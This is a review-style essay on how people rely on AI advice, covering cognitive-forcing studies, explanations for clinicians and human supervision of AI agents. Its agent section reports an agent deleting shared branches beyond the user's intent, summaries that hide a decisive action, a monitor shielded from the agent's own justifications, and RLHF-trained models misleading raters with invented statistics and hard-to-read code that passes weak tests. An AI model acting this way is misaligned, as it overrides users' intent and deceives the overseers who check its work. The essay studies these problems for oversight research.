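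In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people partial explanations to complete. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that these partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete explanations did. This fits the maze experiments, in which people could catch an error by tracing the AI's whole route. Leaving out part of a route may make people think, but it also gives them less to check.

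### Where forcing failed

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues, in which 373 people received biased AI recommendations while making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced the effect of that bias on their decisions.

Removing the recommendation worked better in a similar setting. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. A flag leaves people to decide how to act on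 the information, whereas most forcing designs still end with a recommendation.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether making people stop and think helps in longer conversations. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to influence their choices, for instance by flattering them or favoring a brand. A separate program could warn people when this happened. Without warnings, people followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations. A simple warning lowered this to 53.7 percent. When the warning also required a written response, people followed 63 percent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates.

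The study had only 30 people in each group, too few to show that the written response did harm, but its results give no reason to add one. It also measured compliance only with manipulative recommendations, so the warnings may also have made people more suspicious of good advice. Designers are still extending cognitive forcing to AI agents, for example by asking users questions about an agent's plan before showing its work.

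### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Access to an AI's answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong.

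In the last three experiments, some people earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: prepared AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
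| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When people were not paid for accuracy, 9.2 percent of the answers from those with AI were correct, compared with 27.5 percent from those without it. Yet in the second experiment, people with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

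Payment made people ask for the AI's answer less often and raised their accuracy, but it restored only a few of the missing "I don't know" answers. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI answered about 16 percent of the questions correctly and 76 percent incorrectly, losing an average of 36 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about three cents.

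Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and it was reasonable to expect an AI to know about films. The leading models the researchers tried, such as GPT-5.5, were often right on every question except the hardest. The drop in correct answers is better evidence of overreliance, since some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, we can't tell from the experiments whether payment made people better at judging advice or only warier of it.

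### People who enjoy thinking hard

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thought. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with a short questionnaire, split participants at the median score, and concluded that forcing mainly helped the higher-scoring half. When the AI was wrong, that half made the whole decision correctly 2 percent of the time without forcing and 11 percent with it. For the lower-scoring half, the figures were 3 and about 6 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

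But the two halves may not differ. Both got much better at the simpler step of finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8 to 29 percent in the higher half and from 9 to 26 percent in the lower. The higher half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the lower half showed no significant difference in either trust or liking.

Later findings on need for cognition are mixed. In the study of psychiatric emergencies, cognitive forcing failed particularly among people low in this trait. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that the trait affected overreliance in their hard mazes. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loans, and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low need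 for cognition. They suggest that the trait may matter less when a task is complex.

Cau and Spano's *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (2025) then combined part of the loan data with a study of job candidates, covering 242 people. The AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of what people did. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision. Showing feature attributions instead of a general summary of how the model works multiplied those odds by about 1.5. These figures measure only how readily people followed correct advice.

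When the AI was wrong and unsure, feature attributions made people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking) more likely to copy it, and people with a low need for cognition less likely to. If people who enjoy thinking made better use of explanations, we would expect the opposite. The result comes from only 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = .041), so it could easily be due to chance.

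### Expertise and self-knowledge

Experience in a field can make people less willing to follow AI advice without making them better at judging it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, that is, for specific effort instead of with a general "good job". GPT-4's advice was right in 16 of every 20 cases. The table is calculated from each group's accuracy and the group's error rate when the AI was wrong, and again counts every answer that matched the AI's advice as an acceptance.

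| Group and display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, answer alone | 79% | 66% | 0.41 |
| Online participants, answer alone | 87% | 76% | 0.42 |
| Tutors, highlighted text | 80% | 65% | 0.44 |
| Online participants, highlighted text | 90% | 79% | 0.47 |

The two groups were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but the tutors were less inclined to follow any advice. Because the AI was usually right, they scored lower overall.

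The tutors may not have been experts at this task. Without AI, they judged 70 percent of cases correctly, compared with 71 percent for the online group, and everyone had just completed a short lesson on effective praise.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to protect people either. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of language models rated the advice more favorably but did not rely on it differently. Using a model often is different from knowing how it fails, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people about those failures would help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of spotting misinformation reported slightly more of the chatbot's manipulation, but followed its recommendations about as often as everyone else.

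People who overestimate their own skill rely too little on AI, rejecting advice that is better than their own judgment, as many did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues on true and false statements. Asking them to answer first could lead them to reject more good advice, because they would have an answer to defend. AI can also cause people to overestimate their skill, as the confident wrong answers about films show.

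### Tailored support and gaps between users

If people respond differently to the same design, software could choose a design for each person. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* identifies need for cognition as a particularly relevant trait. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people who score low on it, because they may benefit more and seem to mind it less. But in the psychiatric study, forcing failed most clearly with low scorers, and several other studies found that the trait made no difference. A system that relied on the trait could easily give people the wrong kind of help.

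Buçinca and colleagues also worry that forcing will widen the gap between people who enjoy hard thinking and people who don't, but their data show little sign of this in overall accuracy. With immediate advice, the half who scored higher on enjoyment of hard thinking found the right ingredient 66 percent of the time, and the lower half 45 percent. With forcing, the figures were 68 and 44 percent, and neither change was significant. A gap could still open on the cases where the AI is wrong, which matter most when errors have serious consequences.

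They also propose adapting to the case as well as the person, using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. If the balance of gains and losses in the meal experiment held elsewhere, a system with calibrated confidence scores could have people answer independently first whenever its confidence fell below about 80 percent, and show its advice immediately otherwise. People would face fewer interruptions and lose less good advice, but they would not be prompted to think about the errors the AI makes when it is confident, which are the ones they are most likely to accept.

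## Do explanations and confidence scores help clinicians?

Explanations sometimes make clinicians slightly more accurate, but they have done little to help them notice when an AI system is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

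Clinicians may do better than the online participants in most reliance experiments. They have trained for years, they often have information about the patient that the AI lacks, and the risk of missing a cancer gives them a much stronger reason to check than a five-cent bonus gives a participant. But they have only minutes per patient, and many diagnoses remain uncertain even to a careful expert.

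Experience only partly protects radiologists against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust in the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

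### A biased model with a visible clue

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* the best-known test of whether explanations can protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, six with an AI's ratings of the three diagnoses, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

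Some ratings came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. The table shows how far accuracy moved from the 73 percent that The Hospitalist reported for clinicians without AI.

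| | Ratings alone | Ratings with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models did harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients didn't have. Heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the loss, though this could be due to chance. Clinicians didn't follow the biased models more when heatmaps were shown, as they would be expected to if heatmaps simply made the AI look competent.

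The researchers had expected the heatmaps to reveal the model's bias. For patients over 80, the highlighted areas showed low bone density, which is a sign of age but not of pneumonia. But a clinician had to recognize what the highlighted area was, realize that the model's rating was not based on the lungs, and then discount that rating. A radiologist might have found this easier than the participants did. Even after discounting the rating, a clinician still had to make the diagnosis without help.

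### Marked X-rays, named features and drug choices

Three other studies measured clinicians' accuracy, their confidence and their opinion of the AI. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), physicians received a written diagnosis for each chest X-ray, with or without a mark on the image showing where the problem was. The advice was always correct.

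In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) designed an AI to explain its diagnoses as a dermatologist would. It named features such as gray patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole, and outlined them. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed moles first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its explanation as well.

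In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. A simulated AI recommended a good drug in two-thirds of the cases and a poor one in the rest. Some recommendations came with a list of the four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the recommendation most.

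| What explanations added to the advice | Accuracy | Clinicians' own confidence | Opinion of the AI or its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | +3.4% (not significant) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Chest X-rays, other physicians | +5.7% | No clear change | Rated the advice higher |
| Moles | +0.9 points (not significant) | +12% | Trust rose 18% |
| Antidepressants | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

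The X-ray results suggest that explanations help most when the physician is less expert at the task. But the two gains are not far apart. All the advice was also correct, so a physician who just became less critical of it would have scored higher too.

On moles, the AI's diagnosis alone had already raised balanced accuracy (the average of the rates for melanomas and harmless moles) from 66.2 to 72.3 percent. Adding the reasons made clinicians agree with the AI slightly more often. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 67.9 percent of the time with reasons and 63 percent without, but this difference was not significant. So clinicians became more confident and more trusting without clearly getting better at the diagnosis. Because they always saw the reasons last, practice may also explain some of the extra confidence. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*,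 a later eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, found that such explanations significantly raised accuracy, by 2.8 percentage points. Both results are compatible with a small benefit from explanations.

In the antidepressant study, adding the four facts to wrong advice did not significantly lower clinicians' scores, though people often cite the study as evidence that explanations make bad advice worse. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the experts' preferred drug, clinicians scored 0.357 without AI, 0.298 with wrong advice alone and 0.262 with wrong advice and the four facts. Only the last score was significantly below the score without AI, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the wrong advice.

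The AI's errors in that study were fairly easy to check. In one case it recommended venlafaxine for a patient whose notes, shown on the same screen, mentioned hypertensive heart disease, which makes the drug a poor choice. The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. They scored 0.356 overall with the AI, no better than without it, while accepting every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Clinicians who said they knew machine learning well were more confident but less accurate.

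Another experiment with chest X-rays shows that the type of explanation can matter. In it, 220 physicians received advice that was right in six of eight cases. A local explanation drew boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. A global explanation, meant to convey how the system works in general, showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's. When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8 percent of the time with boxes and 85.3 percent with typical examples. When the advice was wrong, they were correct only 23.6 percent of the time with boxes and 26.1 percent with typical examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

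Boxes also led physicians to agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have accepted the advice more quickly rather than checked it better. However, each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase in errors. The type of explanation did not significantly affect physicians' confidence or how useful they found the advice.

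### Reasoning and sources from language models

Language models can give a physician an argument to follow instead of a region of an image to look at. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or its step-by-step reasoning.

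The last two columns below show how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice. The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was sound and cases where it wasn't.

| Form of advice | GPT-4's first choice right | Gain over no AI | Matched when GPT-4 was right | Matched when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
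| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 percentage points better (0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone. They did better because they followed more of the correct ones, and because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps made it correct more often.

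The advantage over the diagnosis alone remained after statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was correct. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, although that left few cases where an explanation could make much difference.

It is surprising that the list performed poorly, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so people stop thinking of others.

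In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased outputs removed much of the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of cited sources by having 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The study had no group without citations, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the sources rather than from the model's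 answer or a second look at the question.

The physicians' own judgments of the passages went along with a large difference in what they did next:

| | Switched to the right answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage seemed to support the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No passage seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

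Across both rows, physicians switched in 64 percent of the cases where they should have and 35 percent of those where they shouldn't have. This gives a d' of about 0.7, well above the near-zero figure for the hotel reviews. The row totals also show that the passages carried some information. Physicians saw support for the AI in 71 percent of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, compared with 48 percent of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right.

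The dangerous cases are in the top right cell. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and physicians who took such a passage as support for the answer usually abandoned a correct diagnosis or treatment. But this finding rests on 23 decisions, and physicians judged the passages after seeing the answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. They also had to judge every passage, whereas physicians using such a tool at work could skip the sources, as most people did in Kim and colleagues' experiment on factual questions.

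### Displaying uncertainty or acting on it

Showing clinicians the AI's confidence has had little effect. In the mole study, clinicians' average trust in the AI's diagnosis was 6.95 out of 10 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was not, even though they could see its confidence on the display. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was only slightly higher when the AI was confident (7.82 versus 7.69).

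In the experiment with boxes on chest X-rays, the AI displayed confidence scores between 65 and 94 percent. When the advice was right, boxes worked better than typical examples for non-radiologists only if the confidence was high, and for radiologists only if it was low. The researchers had also drawn the boxes more tightly when confidence was high, so it isn't clear whether physicians responded to the score or to the tighter boxes.

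Hospitals can instead use the AI's uncertainty to decide which images physicians should read. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) examined this approach for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure that doctors diagnose partly from chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate on the easier images, and physicians were more accurate on the harder ones. Having the AI read every image first and sending those with high uncertainty to physicians gave better results than either achieved alone.

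Passing uncertain cases to physicians worked because they were better than the AI where its confidence was low. In the income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people were worse than the AI at every level of confidence, and knowing its confidence did not help them. Before adopting this approach, a hospital would need to check that its physicians do better than the AI on the uncertain cases. Even then, no second reader would catch the mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

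### From written cases to the clinic

Nearly all these results come from written cases on a screen, with no interruptions and no patients at risk from a mistake. The advice was wrong unusually often in several of the studies, up to a third of the time in the antidepressant study. The cost-benefit account suggests that clinicians will seldom read the explanations of a product that errs in only one case out of fifty.

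Explanations also take time and effort to read. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. At 240 words a minute, the extra text takes about half a minute per case, or more than 50 minutes a day for a radiologist who reads 100 scans. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that judges how far a cancer has spread, radiologists had the most trust in the explanation that followed clinical reasoning, but it also took the most mental effort. With simpler explanations, they could check individual tumors but not how the software had combined them into a stage.

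Clinicians may just not look. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier large study of explanations for skin images in which participants mostly ignored them.

Alerts also take up clinicians' attention. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues examined a widely used sepsis warning system at a Michigan hospital. It raised alerts for 18 percent of hospitalized patients but missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Adding an explanation to each alert would have given staff more to read, mostly about false alarms.

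### Validation or explanation?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that medicine should rely on thorough validation of AI systems, inside and outside the hospitals that supplied the data, instead of on explanations of single decisions. One argument against explanations is that a heatmap shows which area of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that area did. If the highlighted corner of a mole contains a suspicious feature, the dermatologist will assume that this feature influenced the output, when it may have been something else nearby.

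Chanda and colleagues agree that validation is important but don't think it is enough, because clinicians are responsible for the diagnosis and will rightly be wary of a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. Since heatmaps are ambiguous, Chanda and colleagues named the feature as well as marking it.

Jabbour's experiment supports validation. Measuring accuracy separately for older patients would reveal a model that overdiagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80, whereas hundreds of clinicians were shown evidence of the bias and did not act on it. Jabbour also called for careful validation to find such biases before deployment. Most of the seven questions that *From Algorithm to Bedside* tells clinicians to ask about an AI tool concern validation, such as whether the developers studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong.

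Explanations can also help validate a model, if the people reading them have time to investigate. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look at how it worked showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors. The model could have passed an accuracy test at the same hospital and then failed at one where priests visited more or fewer patients.

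The strongest argument for explanations is that validation can't show a doctor whether the model is wrong about the next patient. But the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment didn't show doctors this either. Doctors also don't necessarily have to explain the model to justify a decision. A dermatologist who removes a mole has to be able to point to something about the mole, and a feature named by the model helps if the dermatologist can see it in the image, even if the model's real reason was different. However, a plausible feature could also help justify a wrong diagnosis.

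## Can explanations help people supervise AI agents and more capable systems?

People who supervise AI agents approve nearly everything the agents ask to do, and seeing the agents' plans and activity logs has so far done little to help them catch mistakes. Critiques written by a second model help people find errors, but researchers have tested these critiques mainly on short programs.

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. A dermatologist can reject an AI's wrong label before it affects the patient, but an agent may delete a file before anyone notices the mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server,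 though the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

Checking an agent's finished work isn't enough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, an agent could copy a password to a public website while writing a program that works.

### Plans, logs and summaries

Supervisors may see a plan before the agent starts, a log while it works and a summary when it finishes. The agent can still carry out a sound plan badly. A log records what the agent did, but the one action that mattered may be hard to find among hundreds. A summary is quick to read, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that it can leave out the decisive action, and that the agent may itself have written the account of why its work is correct. In interviews cited by *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*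 (2026), 17 developers said they supervised agents through spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people supervise an agent that writes a plan before acting. Its 248 participants did six simulated tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest let the agent run. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers those who could not edit plans.

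| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, agent alone | Correct result, person approving each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 42% |
| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| Flights | Sound | 86% | 98% | 91% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 23% |

Averaged over the tasks, people trusted 87 percent of the flawed plans and 87 percent of the sound ones, a d' of zero. He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the flawed plans looked, since they were neatly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. But some of the trust they count as misplaced was reasonable, because people were asked about the outcome, and the flawed plan for the credit card payment usually led to a correct outcome.

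The currency exchange is a clearer failure. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Most people expected the plan to work, even though a tutorial had explained this rule.

For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Approving each step gave people a chance to catch the error. This raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent, though most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

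Editing plans helped a little with the currency exchange, raising correct results to about one person in eight. But people also damaged flawless plans, and success on the alarm task fell from about nine in ten to fewer than eight in ten. None of the four arrangements was significantly more accurate overall. Current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so they should write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws may be harder to see.

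Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried using cognitive forcing to make people examine plans more closely. Their 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks had a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to choose a step and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

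People asked to look for assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed plans than people asked to imagine a step failing (p = .008). But neither group differed significantly from the people who were asked no question, so the study doesn't establish that either question helps. People rated the two questions together as the most helpful, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

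A second analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to reverse the result. In this analysis, looking for assumptions cut the odds of a correct judgment by more than half compared with being asked no question. But the researchers may have coded correct and incorrect judgments the wrong way round, because the analysis also shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw results.

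### Permission requests

Many agents stop to ask permission before they act. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of these requests show only the raw command on a single line. A developer may recognize the command and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect.

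Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users aren't reading the requests. The company therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

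If the testers approved safe commands as often as ordinary users do, their d' was about 0.8 and their c about −1.5. They would have had some ability to recognize danger but an extremely low threshold for approval. The time it takes to check commands could explain this. If one command in 200 is dangerous and each command takes 20 seconds to understand, a developer would have to read for more than an hour, on average, to catch a dangerous one.

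The testers were not working on their own projects, and they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. But the decline over a session fits the explanation in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

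Users rejected 39 percent of plans in Anthropic's data. Reviewing a plan requires one decision about the whole task, and developers often have opinions about how to do it. But users may reject a plan without finding a flaw in it, and people in the experiment by He and colleagues were no better than chance at telling flawed plans from sound ones.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's account of those actions. Anthropic removes that account so that it can't lead the check to a bad decision, and found that the check did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. This evidence is about software, not people, but it is a reason to be careful about putting an agent's justification next to an approval button.

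The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *When Agents Act Unwatched* likewise suggests saving human attention for actions that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain or likely to affect other people. With fewer requests, people would have more time for each one, but software would have to identify which actions need their attention.

### Finding an error in the log

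A better display can help people find an AI agent's errors faster, yet leave them more confident in the agent when they miss one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of how people use records of an agent's actions. In the last one, 12 people tried an interface based on the earlier results. They found errors faster than with the comparison display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations.

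With 12 people, both figures are very imprecise. If the increase in confidence is real, it could offset some of the benefit, because a supervisor who feels sure has little reason to check again. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use a computer. The supervision method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

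### Training that makes errors more convincing

In most of these experiments, people could have found the error by reading carefully. Supervision is harder when the system's answers draw on knowledge the supervisor lacks, or when there isn't time to check them. It may become harder still if developers train the system on the judgments of the people who supervise it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train AI models using human judgments. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss certain kinds of error, training can favor answers that contain them.

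Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what this does to people's judgment. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave ten programming students ten minutes to judge each piece of code. The table compares answers from before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted | All judgments that were mistaken |
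|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely got better at the tasks. People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but their approval of wrong answers on the passages rose much more. Combined with the share of mistaken judgments, this implies that people accepted right answers about as often as before, or less often. Training therefore made it harder for people to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more lenient.

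After training, the passage models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including fake statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied on a few tests of their own, and some faulty programs passed all of them. People spent at least as much time judging the trained models' answers, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

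Wen and colleagues had seen that people check code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests instead of training it directly on human ratings. When they rewarded models for being correct, the models improved and, when wrong, misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

These models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and people had only three minutes to check an answer against a passage that would typically take about 15 minutes to read. The experiment is therefore a reasonable stand-in for supervision in which a person can't check everything, but it doesn't show how often today's models mislead experts who have enough time. In the entrance-exam study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers from a much stronger model, but the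 study did not compare models before and after training.

### Critiques from a second model

Checking an error that a critique points out can be much easier than searching for one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that was supposed to open files only from a folder called "safedir". The program checked only whether the file's location began with that name, so a folder called "safedir2" would also have passed. A critic model quoted the faulty line and explained the problem. A programmer who had overlooked the line could then confirm the error in seconds.

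McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write such critiques. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code, then rewarded the model for critiques that the programmers rated highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

Reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic by itself, but made fewer false claims because they deleted some of its invented problems. They still reported more invented problems and trivial complaints than reviewers without the critic. Those deletions are better evidence of useful human judgment than a rise in acceptance of the model's comments would be.

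The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples, most of which were not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of such answers. This comparison favors the critic because the 24 percent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. A persuasive critique could also have led some reviewers to mark down a good answer.

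McAleese and colleagues used short programs and did not test agents, projects with several files or bugs spread across many lines. Later critics can handle longer work. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of research papers. The most thorough AI reviewer found 64 percent of the known critical flaws, compared with 31 percent for human reviews. At least 3.6 percent of the flaws it reported were invented, as were at least 16.2 percent of those another system reported. The study did not test whether people judge papers better after reading these reviews.

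### Answers that are easy to check

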